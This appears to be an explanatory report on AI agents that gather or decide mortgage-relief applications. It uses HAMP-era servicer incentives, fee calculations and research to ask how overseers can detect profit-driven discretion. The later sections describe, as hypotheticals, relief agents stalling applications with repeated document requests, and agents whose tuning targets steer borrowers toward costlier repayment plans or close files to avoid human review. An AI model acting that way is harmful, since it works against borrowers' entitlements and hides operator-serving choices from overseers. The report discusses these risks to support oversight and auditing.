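# AI Agents That Decide Borrower Relief for Operators Who May Profit From Refusal: Lessons From Mortgage Servicers

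## How mortgage relief is decided, and where AI agents now take part

Mortgage relief changes a home loan's payments or terms to help a borrower who has fallen behind. In the United States, the decision is usually made by a mortgage servicer, the company that collects payments and handles default, most often for someone else who owns the loan. A servicer can let the borrower pause payments, spread missed payments over the coming year, or change the loan's terms. It can also begin foreclosure, which ends with the sale of the house. The servicer earns more from some of these outcomes than from others, so it may have a financial interest in which one it chooses.

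Servicers have begun to hand parts of this work to AI agents, programs that can talk with borrowers, read documents and act in the servicer's systems. The servicer is then the agent's operator, which means it deploys the agent and writes its instructions, and it keeps any financial stake it already had in the decision. The fullest record of how servicers with such stakes behaved comes from the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP), under which the US Treasury paid for changes to troubled loans from 2009 onwards.

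Any rule for granting relief leaves some discretion to whoever applies it, and even an honest decision-maker needs that discretion. A refusal over a missing pay slip may come from a careful reading of the file, or from a habit of finding gaps when refusal is profitable. The HAMP record and recent experiments on language-model agents both bear on whether an overseer, such as a regulator or the owner of the loan, can tell honest discretion from discretion used for the operator's gain.

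### Borrower, servicer, investor and Treasury

The servicer works for the investor, who owns the loan or the securities backed by it and bears the loss if the loan defaults. The Congressional Research Service's *Mortgage Servicing and Selected Policy Issues* (2025) explains that two parties split this role for many American loans. Holders of mortgage securities own the payments, while a guarantor such as Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies, absorbs the loss from default. Both are principals, meaning that the servicer's decision ought to serve their interests. The servicing contract and federal and state rules determine which kinds of relief the servicer may offer and when it may foreclose.

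Each kind of relief affects the borrower's payments differently. A repayment plan raises the monthly bill by adding missed payments to the regular ones. Forbearance lowers or suspends payments for a while, and the borrower makes them up later. A loan modification makes the payment affordable through a lasting change to the terms, such as a lower interest rate or a longer repayment period. Servicers generally offer the cheapest option, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a modification benefits the investor when changing and keeping the loan costs less than foreclosing. The contracts are mostly designed to hold down the investor's expenses. The borrower's protection comes from federal servicing rules, which took effect in 2014, when HAMP was already well under way.

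HAMP added Treasury as another principal, with public money and a public aim. More than a hundred servicers joined by contract, and together they handled about 80 percent of the residential mortgage debt then being serviced, according to a paper from the FHFA, the federal agency that regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

### One application, from first call to permanent modification

Treasury wrote the program's rules, set out in Making Home Affordable's *MHA Handbook v4.4* (2014), and servicers applied them. In April 2016 SIGTARP, the inspector general for the bailout fund behind HAMP, published *Non-Bank Private Mortgage Servicers Who Have Already Received More Than $1 Billion*, which lists the decisions left to servicers: eligibility, entry to a trial, the step from trial to permanent modification, the new interest rate, the monthly payment and removal from the program. An invented case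 shows where each decision arises. A borrower earns $4,000 a month before tax, owes $1,800 a month for the mortgage, property tax and insurance, and has missed three payments.

The servicer made its first decision, what to offer the borrower, before the borrower applied. Treasury counted four telephone calls at different times of day and two letters, spread over at least 30 days, as a reasonable effort to reach a borrower. Each contact had to mention HAMP and describe the papers it required. Servicers could still steer borrowers away from HAMP. In about a year of Treasury's reviews, SIGTARP identified at least 19 instances in which Nationstar, a large non-bank servicer, gave struggling borrowers no application package and offered them a less favourable repayment plan. For the borrower in the example, a twelve-month repayment plan would have raised the monthly bill from $1,800 to $2,250, more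 than half of gross income.

Next, the borrower sent proof of income and an account of the hardship. The servicer judged whether the application was complete, meaning that it included every document the servicer required. The time limit for a decision started only then.

The servicer then calculated the borrower's income and compared the mortgage payment with it. A presentation by Making Home Affordable (2012), the Treasury initiative that included HAMP, described the main test. Under the original rules, by then called Tier 1, the payment had to exceed 31 percent of verified gross monthly income and the borrower had to live in the house. The borrower in the example, whose payment is 45 percent of income, passes. A second tier, added in 2012, also admitted borrowers whose payments were at or below 31 percent.

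The result depends heavily on the income figure. Suppose another borrower pays $1,300 a month on the same $4,000 income, a ratio of 32.5 percent. If the servicer counts some irregular overtime and puts income at $4,400, the ratio drops to 29.5 percent and the borrower fails Tier 1. In four of eight quarters, Treasury found that Select Portfolio Servicing had not consistently followed the rules for calculating income.

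The same figure set the new payment. Under guidelines the Treasury Department (2009) issued that March, the lender first had to bring the payment down to 38 percent of income, here $1,520. Treasury then matched each further dollar the lender or investor cut, down to 31 percent, or $1,240. Of the $560 a month the borrower saves, the investor gives up $420 and Treasury pays $140.

Before offering those terms, the servicer ran the net present value (NPV) test, which HuffPost called a standardized calculation. The test compares what the loan is worth to the investor with and without the modification. A borrower who passed entered a trial period at the lower payment. The servicer then decided whether the trial had gone well enough to make the modification permanent.

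Once a borrower was in the program, the servicer still had to credit each payment to the right account. Three missed payments counted as redefault and removed the borrower from the program, so a clerical error could bring someone who was paying closer to losing their place. Treasury's examiners found that Nationstar and Ocwen, the largest HAMP servicer, had each improperly removed several homeowners.

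### How many applied, and how many servicers refused

Treasury aimed HAMP at 3 to 4 million homeowners who were in default or at imminent risk of it, a goal it restated in a 2009 directive to servicers. The program fell well short, having modified the mortgages of 1.7 million homeowners by the time it closed to new applicants at the end of 2016. By the summer of 2021, Treasury had paid $3.9 billion to 160 servicers, $10.7 billion to investors and $7.1 billion to homeowners, according to SIGTARP's *Treasury's Public Reporting on the Home Affordable Modification Program* (2021). About 645,000 homeowners were still in the program then.

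Homeowners could miss out on lasting relief when they applied, during a trial, or after getting a permanent modification. From December 2009 through April 2015, 5.7 million homeowners applied and servicers turned down about 4 million of them, or 70 percent, DS News reported, citing Treasury's database and SIGTARP's analysis. Others started a trial but never got a permanent modification. The Treasury Department's *Program Performance Report First Quarter 2015* (2015) counts 2.31 million trials started and 1.48 million permanent modifications, with only about 43,000 trials still running. Most of the failed trials dated from the early period, before Treasury required servicers to verify income before a trial. By the end of 2015, about 32 percent of borrowers with a permanent modification had fallen out of the program.

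A denial rate of 70 percent does not by itself show wrongful denial, the refusal of relief to a borrower who met the written conditions. A program with strict conditions will turn away many people who do not meet them. According to HousingWire, the leading reasons servicers gave were incomplete applications, homeowners who withdrew or did not accept an offered trial, and incomes outside the limits. The inspector general answered that all of these reasons placed the cause with the homeowner, while Treasury's own reviews kept finding lost paperwork and miscalculated income at the largest servicers.

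In its defence, Treasury also pointed to what happened to homeowners whom servicers had refused or dropped from HAMP. DS News reported that 58 percent of them received another modification or otherwise resolved the delinquency, and 22 percent went into foreclosure. This is good evidence that homeowners could often still resolve the delinquency after a refusal. But it does little to show that the refusals were correct, because the 58 percent would include a borrower whom the servicer wrongly refused and then moved into a worse private modification. Treasury and its inspector general continued to dispute what the totals meant.

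### Three degrees of authority for a relief agent

A relief agent is an AI system that gathers a borrower's case and recommends or makes the decision on relief. Operators choose how much authority to give it. With the least authority, the agent only asks the borrower for documents and checks them against a list. With more, it also reads the file, calculates the borrower's income and proposes an answer to an employee, who decides. With full authority, the agent makes the decision itself, and the letter goes out without any person having judged the case.

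An agent that only collects documents does not strictly meet the definition. It is still relevant because an incomplete application was one of the most common grounds for refusal under HAMP. Whoever declares an application incomplete has in practice decided it for as long as that declaration stands. An operator could truthfully say that its agent never denies anyone, even if the agent holds up applications by repeatedly asking for more bank statements.

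An AI agent that is meant only to recommend can in practice decide, if the employee reviewing its proposals accepts every one after a few seconds. National Mortgage Professional's *The Algorithmic Servicer* (2026), a trade-magazine overview, also points out that if a model sends an application to the wrong queue, human review after the legal deadline generally does not cure the violation. The federal deadlines apply whether a specialist or an AI system does the work, and the servicer is legally responsible in both cases.

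In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners that sorts AI systems along similar lines. The federal government now calls AI "Super Intelligence". The OCC (2026) suggests classifying a system by the potential consequences of its actions, the transfer of agency to it and the degree of human oversight, and giving less weight to technical sophistication. A simple rules-based program that can start transactions may pose more risk than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. This approach is sensible for relief agents, because a crude completeness check can cause someone to lose their house. However, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. It also covers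 only banks, and non-bank companies already serviced 56 percent of the mortgages in HAMP at the end of 2015.

### What servicers and suppliers say AI does in 2026

A survey covered by McNamara (2026) in *5 practices helping mortgage companies implement AI* found that the typical mortgage company was well behind the average bank, insurer or financial technology firm in developing AI. Many servicers still use AI every day to summarize calls, sort borrowers' messages, review documents and answer questions by chat or voice, according to National Mortgage Professional. Automated workflows for relief applications are at an earlier stage, and some institutions are now moving them from pilot programs into production.

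The most ambitious public deployment is at Carrington Mortgage Services, a servicer that also took part in HAMP. In July 2026 it chose agents from the supplier Kastle for its contact centers, where they will work either on their own or as assistants to staff (Lee, 2026, *Carrington's $200B in servicing goes AI-native with Kastle deal*). The companies intend the autonomous agents to complete some customer service and collections tasks from beginning to end. National Mortgage Professional's *Carrington Deploys AI Agents For Servicing And Collections* (2026) adds that this increases the risk when an agent handles a distressed borrower or a complicated request for relief, and that the controls are still unproven in live use. Kastle says its technology is in production at eight of the 25 largest US servicers, but this count covers every use of the product, so it doesn't show how many servicers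 involve agents in relief decisions.

These agents can take actions as well as talk. Kastle announced in April 2026 that its agent Avery can retrieve loan information from MSP, a widely used servicing system owned by ICE Mortgage Technology, and carry out servicing actions there without a person's help. National Mortgage News' *Kastle AI integrates with ICE's mortgage servicing system* lists payments, task creation and loan notes among the actions.

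Suppliers also describe which tasks they reserve for people. Seiright draws the clearest line. Under its published playbook, the agent collects the papers, checks that they are complete and drafts the decision letter, but may not determine eligibility or approve or deny an application. ICE Mortgage Technology's *The AI-native mortgage* (2026) reserves final underwriting decisions on approvals, pricing and disclosures for people when a loan is first made. For servicing, it requires a person to authorize the movement of cash, payments out of escrow and remittances to investors, but it does not list refusals of relief. ICE may well count a refusal among the "sensitive actions" that it elsewhere keeps under human authority, but the statement does not make this clear. The statement also describes only ICE's own AI, and other AI runs on ICE's system too.

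Set against the steps of a HAMP application, the public accounts place AI near every decision:

| Step | What the servicer decided under HAMP | What AI does there in 2026, by company and trade accounts |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Whether to offer an application or some other plan | Calls the borrower, classifies the hardship and hands over to a specialist (Seiright) |
| Documents | Whether the application was complete | Collects papers and checks them against the servicer's list (Seiright) |
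| Eligibility and terms | Whether the borrower qualified, and for what | Can recommend a form of relief (National Mortgage Professional) |
| Answer | Whether to offer a trial or refuse | Drafts the letter; a person decides (Seiright) |
| After modification | How to credit payments, and whether to end the borrower's place | Processes payments and records activity (National Mortgage News) |

Some in the industry expect agents to go further. In *Why I Believe AI is the Future of Mortgage Servicing*, Amy Hennig, director of product at the servicing company Valon, argues for automation on the grounds that servicing involves an overwhelming number of decisions, including those about relief, and that much of the work is highly repetitive. Valon made a deal with Carrington in May 2026 and hopes to challenge ICE and Sagent, the two suppliers that dominate servicing software, according to National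 Mortgage News' *How Valon and Carrington plan to crack a servicing tech duopoly* (2026). National Mortgage Professional's *New American Funding Extends AI Push To Borrower Calls* warns that with automation, one wrongly configured instruction could repeat the same mistake across a large number of borrowers. Human servicing has also produced repeated errors. In 2019 and early 2020, long before the Kastle deal, Treasury found that Carrington had inaccurately recalculated HAMP borrowers' payments 99 times.

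Automated relief decisions are older than AI agents. Servicers of Fannie Mae loans already use Fannie Mae's *Servicing Management Default Underwriter (SMDU)*, software that evaluates a loan against Fannie Mae's policy and returns a decision in real time. Fannie Mae, which bears the loss, writes the rules and rewards servicers for following the result by relieving them of some liability for the decision. A servicer that configures its own relief agent instead sets the rules itself, though its earnings may depend on the decision.

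As of early December 2026, no public evidence shows an AI agent issuing final denials of mortgage relief. This lack of evidence is hard to interpret because servicers have little duty to tell the public what their agents do. Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), in force since August, requires servicers to keep written policies on AI, hold their vendors to equal standards, and disclose their uses and safeguards to Fannie Mae on request. Freddie Mac's *Servicing Updates* (2025) announced a governance framework that took effect in March 2026 and also calls for internal and external audits. Fannie Mae's framework reserves no decision for a human, so a servicer that kept its policies in order and obeyed the law and its contract could let an agent refuse relief without breaching the framework's terms, and Fannie Mae would learn of it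 only by asking.

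## Working out what the operator earns from each outcome

An overseer can estimate a servicer's financial stake in a relief decision before reading any case files, using the servicing contract, the fee schedule and the servicer's borrowing rate. The overseer lists what the servicer would receive and pay if it modified the loan, put the borrower on a temporary plan, waited, or foreclosed. The differences may be only a few hundred dollars a loan, and they do not always favour refusal.

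### What a servicer earns and spends

Levitin and Twomey's *Mortgage Servicing* (2011) describes in detail the business as it stood when HAMP began. A servicer's basic income is the servicing fee, an annual percentage of the unpaid balance, which it takes out of borrowers' payments before passing the rest to investors. The rate ran from 0.25 percent for prime loans backed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to 0.5 percent for subprime loans. On one pool of 9,588 loans with a balance of $1.934 billion, 0.5 percent came to about $9.67 million in the first year. Under many contracts, the servicer stops receiving the fee when a borrower stops paying. The fee still accrues, and the servicer collects it, without interest, once the borrower resumes payment or the house is sold.

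Servicers also earn float, the interest on money they hold before passing it on. For example, a borrower may pay on the first of the month, but the servicer may not pass the payment on until the 25th.

Servicers also earn fees when a borrower defaults. The late fee is typically 5 percent of the monthly payment, and the servicer can add charges for inspections, valuations and legal work. Late and collection fees made up nearly 15 percent of Ocwen's servicing income in 2007. Countrywide, then the largest servicer, collected $285 million in late fees in 2006. A servicer can earn even more by buying default services from its own subsidiaries. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Countrywide's subsidiaries marked up the price of lawn mowing and inspections, often by 100 percent or more, and Countrywide paid $108 million in 2010 to settle.

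The servicer's advances count against this income. When a borrower stops paying, the servicer must keep sending investors the missed principal and interest, and must also cover property tax and insurance. It recovers this money from the sale of the house before investors are paid. If the sale brings in too little, it can usually recover the principal and interest from other loans in the pool. But it earns no interest on the advances, so its real cost is the cost of borrowing the money until the house is sold. A modification can let the servicer recover its advances sooner, because servicers can reimburse themselves when they modify a loan.

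Staff time is the other large cost. Investors reimburse foreclosure expenses, but they usually do not pay for the labour of arranging a modification or repayment plan. Published estimates of the cost of a modification range from $500 to more than $1,000, though Levitin and Twomey note that none was published with an explanation of its method.

HAMP's bonuses were meant to cover this gap. Under the November 2010 terms, Treasury paid the servicer $1,000 when a trial modification became permanent, then up to $1,000 a year ($83.33 a month) for up to three years while the borrower kept paying. To qualify for the monthly payments, the modification had to cut the borrower's housing cost by at least 6 percent, and the payments could not exceed half of that cut. A modification that lasted three years therefore earned the servicer up to $4,000, unless Treasury withheld the money.

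### One loan of $200,000

Levitin and Twomey use the example of a loan with $200,000 outstanding, a fixed rate of 8 percent and 30 years remaining. The monthly payment is $1,467.53 and the late fee is $73.38. The servicer borrows at 5 percent, and in this simplified case it earns no servicing fee or float during default.

Suppose first that the servicer does nothing. Each month it advances another $1,467.53, and each advance costs $6.11 a month to fund. In month *n* it carries *n* advances, so its total funding cost is $6.11 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2, while its late fees total $73.38 × *n*. It is $312 ahead after six months and $404 ahead after twelve. In the second year, each month's funding cost exceeds the late fee, so the accumulated profit is gone after 23 months, and after 24 the servicer has lost $73.

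Levitin and Twomey conclude that servicers gain by keeping borrowers in a "fee sweatbox" until the most profitable point and then selling the house quickly. That point depends heavily on the servicer's borrowing rate, coming after 20 months at 3 percent and after only six at 10 percent. It also depends on other fees. In one illustration, Levitin and Twomey add $3,533 in such fees over 42 months, or about $84 a month, using a total from research on mortgage claims in bankruptcy. At that rate, the $73 loss after two years becomes a profit of about $1,950.

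Suppose the servicer modifies the loan by cutting the rate to 2 percent, the median in HAMP. The payment falls by half, to $739.24. At a fee of 0.5 percent, the servicer earns $83.33 in fees in the first month and slightly less in each later month, plus about $2 a month in float. That adds up to $1,013 over a year, so a modification that cost $1,000 pays for itself in the twelfth month. (In the paper's text, the total for the year is $949.55 and the break-even is in month 13, but the monthly amounts listed in the paper add up to $1,013.) At a fee of 0.25 percent, the same modification takes two years to pay for itself.

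Under the paper's rule, the servicer gains from modifying a loan if *R* × *N* is greater than *M*, where *R* is the servicer's monthly income from the loan once it is performing again, *N* is the number of months before the borrower redefaults, and *M* is the cost of the modification. The rule leaves out income from default because a failed modification only postpones that income, assuming that foreclosure takes as long and costs as much whenever it begins. Leaving it out is less convincing when a modification lasts, because the servicer then gives up the default income altogether. If that income is large, *R* × *N* has to cover it as well as *M*.

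HAMP's bonuses cut the break-even from about a year to four months. The calculation counts the $1,000 bonus as only $387, because just under 39 percent of trials had become permanent by then and the servicer earned no bonus for its work on the others. The break-even rises to six months if the monthly bonus is discounted in the same way. In both cases, most of the servicer's risk lay in the trial, and the servicer helped to decide how many trials succeeded.

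If a borrower on a repayment plan has missed three payments and makes them up over a year, the monthly bill rises to $1,834. The servicer collects its normal fee and float, about $1,044 over the year, and pays about $119 to finance its earlier advances while it recovers them. It also spends some staff time, though less than on a modification if nobody has to verify income or rewrite the loan.

At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, foreclosure is worth about $90,000 to the investor today if the house sells after two years for $100,000, net of legal and selling costs. That figure includes the advances the investor receives before the sale. At the same rate, the modified loan is worth about $127,000 after the servicing fee if the borrower pays for the full thirty years.

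| Outcome | Servicer's net result | Investor | Borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modification, no bonus | $13 after one year | About $127,000 if the loan performs to the end | Pays $739 a month |
| Modification with HAMP's bonuses | $2,013 after one year, if the trial succeeds | The same, plus Treasury's contribution | Pays $739 a month |
| Twelve-month repayment plan | About $925 after one year, less staff time | The original payments, if the borrower keeps up | Pays $1,834 a month |
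| Delay | $404 after one year | Advances now, which the servicer takes back later | Owes $18,491 more |
| Foreclosure sale after two years | From a $73 loss to a gain of about $1,950, depending on fees | About $90,000 | Loses the house |

In this example, the investor would lose about $37,000 if the servicer foreclosed on a borrower who could have kept up the lower payment. The servicer makes that decision, although its own results differ by at most about $2,000. If the house would sell for $150,000 instead, foreclosure would be worth about $136,000 to the investor, who would then prefer it. The servicer's figures would stay the same, because it takes its money out of the sale proceeds before the investor is paid.

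Without a bonus, the repayment plan is the servicer's best outcome in the first year unless default fees are high. It is also the plan the borrower is least likely to manage, because its payments are larger than the one the borrower has already missed. If it fails, the servicer has spent little and goes back to collecting late fees. Nationstar's use of repayment plans in place of HAMP applications therefore makes some financial sense, although this does not prove the motive.

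### The case that pay favoured foreclosure

Levitin and Twomey see the central problem as one of incentives: a servicer pays for a modification upfront and may never recover the money, while a foreclosure brings reimbursement and fees. Frequent redefaults made this worse. Of loans modified in 2008 and 2009, 24.3 percent were at least 60 days behind again within three months, and 57 percent within a year. Most modifications that cost $1,000 would therefore have failed before the servicer recovered the money. Levitin and Twomey suggest that HAMP's bonuses probably had to be about ten times larger to change servicers' behaviour.

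That conclusion depends on how long the servicer is prepared to wait. The other 43 percent of modifications lasted at least a year. If each of them lasted three years, it would bring in nearly $3,000 in fees and float on the example loan. Averaged over all modifications, counting nothing from the failures, that is about $1,275 each, which covers the $1,000. A servicer with cheap funding could reasonably take that risk, and the paper acknowledges that some would, but one short of cash might not be able to.

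A shortage of cash did not always lead servicers to foreclose, however. In 2008 Ocwen began modifying loans aggressively, and even forgave principal, partly because advances were draining its funds and credit was tight. Once a borrower was up to date, Ocwen no longer had to advance that borrower's payments.

Pay can also affect which kind of modification a servicer chooses. Forgiving $50,000 of principal on the example loan would cost the servicer $250 a year in fees, while cutting the interest rate would barely change the fee. Among 582,363 modifications by fifteen large servicers in 2009, loans that banks held for themselves made up 38 percent of the total but 92 percent of those with principal reductions. Loans in private-label securities, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac do not guarantee, made up 30 percent of the total and 8 percent of those with principal reductions. This gap is consistent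 with fees influencing servicers' choices, but some contracts for securitized loans also restricted principal reductions, so fees may not explain all of it.

Some deals tried to fix the problem by having the servicer hold the slice of the securities that absorbs the first losses. This gives the servicer a reason to protect the loans' value, but only while that slice is worth something. A severe downturn wipes out the slice, so the servicer loses that incentive when its decisions matter most.

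### When the profitable decision is to modify

The prediction that servicers will lean towards foreclosure assumes that modification is unprofitable for them. In *Mortgage Servicing Fees and Servicer Incentives During Loss Mitigation*, Diop and Zheng look for a way the same pay could encourage modification. When the servicing fee on a loan is higher, the servicer recovers the cost of a modification sooner, so a self-interested servicer should modify the loans that pay it most.

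The data cover 6.37 million loans in 2,789 private-label deals from 2002 to 2006, handled by 75 servicers. The servicers' fees ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 percent and averaged 0.366 percent. When the analysis accounted for the loan, the borrower and the local market, a fee about 0.126 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher went with a 9.5 percent greater chance that the servicer would modify a defaulted loan. Servicers also modified high-fee loans slightly sooner. On paper, the fee should not affect which delinquent borrowers get relief after these adjustments.

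The effect was much stronger where the servicer was also the trustee, which is supposed to monitor servicing for the investors. In those cases, the same difference in fees raised the chance of modification by about 79 percent. Self-oversight alone would not explain why these servicers favour the loans with the highest fees, though it may make them feel freer to modify loans in general.

Diop and Zheng also found that once a modified loan was 120 days behind again, the servicer was about 18 percent less likely to foreclose on it than on an unmodified loan that was equally late. The servicer was lenient mainly on loans with high fees. This leniency is surprising because the borrowers had already had a second chance, but the servicer probably wanted time to recover what it had spent on the modification. Overall, high-fee loans were still slightly more likely to end in foreclosure.

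Riskier loans carry higher fees, so the correlation could come from the loans' risk rather than the fees. The timing partly addresses this concern, because the parties set the fee before the loans went into the securities, and on average a year or more before default. Diop and Zheng make three further checks. They first match loans with fees of at least 0.5 percent to similar loans with lower fees at the same servicer, and the results hold. But matching can only account for differences recorded in the data.

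The second check uses a jump in fees where the loan reaches 80 percent of the house's value. The average fee was 0.43 percent just above that line and 0.34 percent just below it, and servicers modified more of the loans above it. But 80 percent is also a common threshold for requiring mortgage insurance, so more than the fee may change there, which weakens the evidence. The result also loses statistical significance in the narrowest band around the line with the full set of controls.

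The most persuasive check uses loans that moved to a new servicer after securitization, because the new servicer had no part in setting the fee. Among about 117,500 matched loans transferred to 17 new servicers, higher fees again led to more modifications, and the effect was larger than in the full sample. The original fee could still reflect risks that the controls miss, and Diop and Zheng acknowledge that causation is hard to prove firmly without an experiment. But three methods with different weaknesses all link higher fees to more modifications, so a causal effect is the most plausible explanation.

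These findings do not show that investors lost money on the modifications, and many of the borrowers presumably benefited. For an overseer, though, a servicer that grants relief according to its own fee is misusing its discretion as much as one that refuses for profit, and it may turn away some borrowers with low-fee loans as a result. An audit that examined only denials would miss the cases where the servicer granted relief because of its fee.

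### The case that refusal was often right

A simpler explanation for the scarcity of modifications is that many would have lost investors money. Adelino, Gerardi and Willen (2009), in *Why Don't Lenders Renegotiate More Home Mortgages?*, followed borrowers for a year after they first fell 60 days behind. Fewer than 3 percent received a modification that lowered their payment, and fewer than 8 percent received any modification. Servicers began foreclosure on about half.

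If servicers refused relief because of how they were paid, they should have been more generous with loans they owned themselves, where they bore the loss. Adelino and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how often servicers reduced payments on those loans and on private-label ones. They argue that both investors and servicers that owned loans had reason to limit modifications. About 30 percent of seriously delinquent borrowers became current again without a modification, so relief for them would have wasted the lender's money. Many others defaulted again within six months of a modification, by which time the house might be worth less.

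For the example loan, suppose that 57 percent of modified borrowers redefault, each after six months, and that the house holds its value. The average modification is then worth about $107,000 to the investor, still well above the $90,000 from certain foreclosure. But if 30 percent of borrowers would recover unaided, and a recovered loan is worth its full $200,000, then refusing to modify is worth about $123,000 on average. Refusal is worth more than modification once the share who would recover unaided passes roughly 15 percent.

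So an honest servicer could refuse many borrowers like this one. But the calculation overstates the case for refusal, because it counts a loan as cured once it becomes current again, even though it could fall behind later. An average of 30 percent is also a poor guide to whether a borrower whose mortgage takes 45 percent of income will recover. To use or test this defence, an overseer needs recovery rates for borrowers in similar circumstances.

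One reply to the comparison with lenders' own loans is that something else may have held back both groups. Adelino and colleagues mention a shortage of qualified staff, which would slow work on every loan a servicer handled. This fits Levitin and Twomey's account, in which servicers automate payment processing and spend too little in good years on staff who can handle defaults. Adelino and colleagues answer that it would be a remarkable coincidence if different obstacles produced such similar rates. That is a fair point, but it doesn't rule out a staff shortage, which would affect both groups.

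Piskorski, Seru and Vig had reached the opposite conclusion in 2009 by comparing foreclosure rates on securitized loans with those on loans that lenders kept on their books. Adelino and colleagues object that foreclosure rates are a poor measure of renegotiation, because many borrowers in the data had neither lost their houses nor paid off their loans when the records ended. They instead count modifications directly, using an algorithm they had checked against other data. Their claim is somewhat narrower in the published version, *Why don't Lenders renegotiate more home mortgages?* (Adelino, Gerardi and Willen, 2013), which reports similarly small rates "in particular during the early part of the financial crisis".

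Later studies again put more weight on servicers' pay. Diop and Zheng summarize a 2018 study in which Kruger argues that servicers usually had broad discretion to modify loans but found foreclosure more rewarding, because their contracts reimbursed foreclosure costs and paid nothing for avoiding foreclosure. Aiello found in a 2022 study that servicers short of money foreclosed aggressively on private-label loans because they could not keep up the advances, and that this hurt investors.

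These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests. Redefault and unaided recovery can explain why servicers modified few loans overall, but not why the servicer's fee should affect which of several otherwise similar borrowers gets help. A low approval rate is therefore poor evidence of self-serving conduct, and it is much better evidence if approvals vary with what the servicer earns from them.

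### The same list for a relief agent

A servicer that deploys a relief agent still collects its servicing fee and late fees, and it must still advance payments. The biggest change is in the cost of handling a case. If an agent cuts the cost of a modification from $1,000 to $200, the servicer of the example loan recovers its outlay in the third month instead of the twelfth, or in the fifth if its fee is only 0.25 percent. That removes much of the financial case against modifying. Agents could also take on more cases in a downturn without months of hiring and training, so servicers could no longer use a staff shortage as an excuse.

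An agent also makes delay cheaper. A servicer with human staff had to pay someone to request the same bank statement four times. An agent can repeat the request at almost no cost while late fees continue to accrue. If the servicer profits most when a case ends twelve months into default, an overseer should look closely at how long the agent's cases stay open and what the servicer earns in the meantime.

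The supplier of the agent may have a separate interest. In an invented example, the servicer's contract pays the supplier $40 for each case the agent closes without human help, while passing a case to an employee costs the servicer $150. It is easy to check whether a real contract has this structure. The supplier earns the same $40 whether the agent arranges a modification or closes the file as incomplete, but closing the file takes far less computing and fewer conversations. The servicer saves $110 whenever the agent keeps a case, which is much more than the first-year profit of $13 on an unsubsidized modification. That gives the servicer a reason to avoid human review, which borrowers with irregular income or an unusual hardship need most.

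The targets an operator uses to tune and judge the agent can also steer it toward the operator's financial interest, even when they look harmless. Managers have long done something similar with employees, and former Bank of America staff alleged that the bank paid bonuses tied to foreclosures. If the operator selects the version of the agent that collects the most cash within 90 days, the repayment plan on the example loan counts for $5,503 and the modification for $2,218. The selected version will therefore tend to steer borrowers to repayment plans, even if its instructions never mention profit. A target for low redefault would favour an agent that turns away risky borrowers, including some who meet the written conditions. A target for short handling times would favour one that closes incomplete files quickly.

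The overseer needs the supplier's contract and the tuning targets as well as the servicing contract. It should also ask for the servicer's current borrowing rate and any invoices from affiliated companies, since either can change which outcome pays best. It can then calculate the operator's income from each outcome for several typical loans, with high and low fees and at different stages of default. It can write down the most profitable decision for each loan before it looks at what the agent decided.

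## Writing the decision rule and finding the discretion it leaves

An overseer who knows which decision pays the operator most still needs a standard for which decision is correct. HAMP's standard for the last step of an application was a formula that required the servicer to offer a modification if the borrower met the eligibility conditions and the NPV test was positive. The test left out the servicer's own pay, so the servicer's financial interest could affect the result only through the figures the servicer entered or the decisions it made before running the test.

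### The NPV test as a formula

The team that built the test reduced each loan's future to four paths, as Holden, Kelly and colleagues explain in *The HAMP NPV Model*. With or without a modification, the borrower either resumes paying or defaults and loses the house. The modified loan and the unmodified loan each have a value to the investor:

*Value = (chance of default × recovery after default) + (chance of repayment × value of the payments)*

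The recovery is what the investor gets from selling the house, after legal costs, property tax and insurance. The model discounts the recovery and the payments to present value, and adds Treasury's subsidies to the value of the modified loan. The NPV is the value of the modified loan minus the value of the unmodified one.

The figures below are illustrative. The recovery is lower after a failed modification because the investor sells the house later.

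| Loan | Chance of repayment | Value if repaid | Chance of default | Recovery after default | Value to the investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 20% | $200,000 | 80% | $105,000 | $124,000 |
| Modified, 40% redefault | 60% | $165,000 | 40% | $95,000 | $137,000 |
| Modified, 60% redefault | 40% | $165,000 | 60% | $95,000 | $123,000 |

If 40 percent of such borrowers redefault, the modification is worth $13,000 more than leaving the loan alone, and relief is due. If the servicer assumes 60 percent, the modification is worth $1,000 less and the servicer can refuse, although nothing about the borrower's income, papers or house has changed. The result changes at a redefault rate of about 59 percent. With redefault at 40 percent, the test also fails if the assumed chance of unaided recovery rises from 20 to 34 percent, or if a higher house value adds $33,000 to both recovery figures.

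A borrower who is more likely than not to redefault, say with a 55 percent chance, can still pass. Holden and colleagues emphasize that a modification creates value mainly by lowering the chance of default, so a high redefault rate is not in itself a reason to refuse.

After a negative result, the servicer could still modify the loan if the investor agreed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required a modification unless the result was worse than minus $5,000. If either company had backed the example loan, the borrower would have qualified even at 60 percent redefault.

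### Who supplied the figures

SIGTARP's *The Net Present Value Test's Impact on the Home Affordable Modification Program* (2012) counts 44 inputs that servicers entered, 39 of them specific to the decision. Treasury set another 12 assumptions itself. The main figures came from these sources:

| Figure | Who supplied it | What the servicer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Gross income | The borrower sent papers; the servicer calculated the figure | How to count irregular pay |
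| House value | The servicer, from a valuation | The type and date of the valuation |
| Credit score | The servicer, from a credit report | The date of the score |
| Balance, interest rate and missed payments | The servicer, from its own records | Nothing, apart from errors |
| Terms of the modification | The servicer, following Treasury's order of steps | Whether to forgive principal |
| Chance of default, with and without modification | Treasury's model | The redefault rate, at very large servicers only |
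| House-price forecasts, foreclosure times and costs | Treasury, using housing agencies' data | Nothing |
| Discount rate | Freddie Mac's weekly mortgage rate | A premium of up to 2.5 percentage points |
| Modification fees and mortgage insurance | The servicer | The amounts |

The exception for very large servicers applied to the redefault rate, the figure that decides the example above. According to MortgageOrb's *Freddie Provides HAMP NPV Model Guidance*, servicers with more than $40 billion in loans could use their own version of the model, but could change only that rate. They had to persuade Freddie Mac, which checked compliance for Treasury, that their rate predicted losses better.

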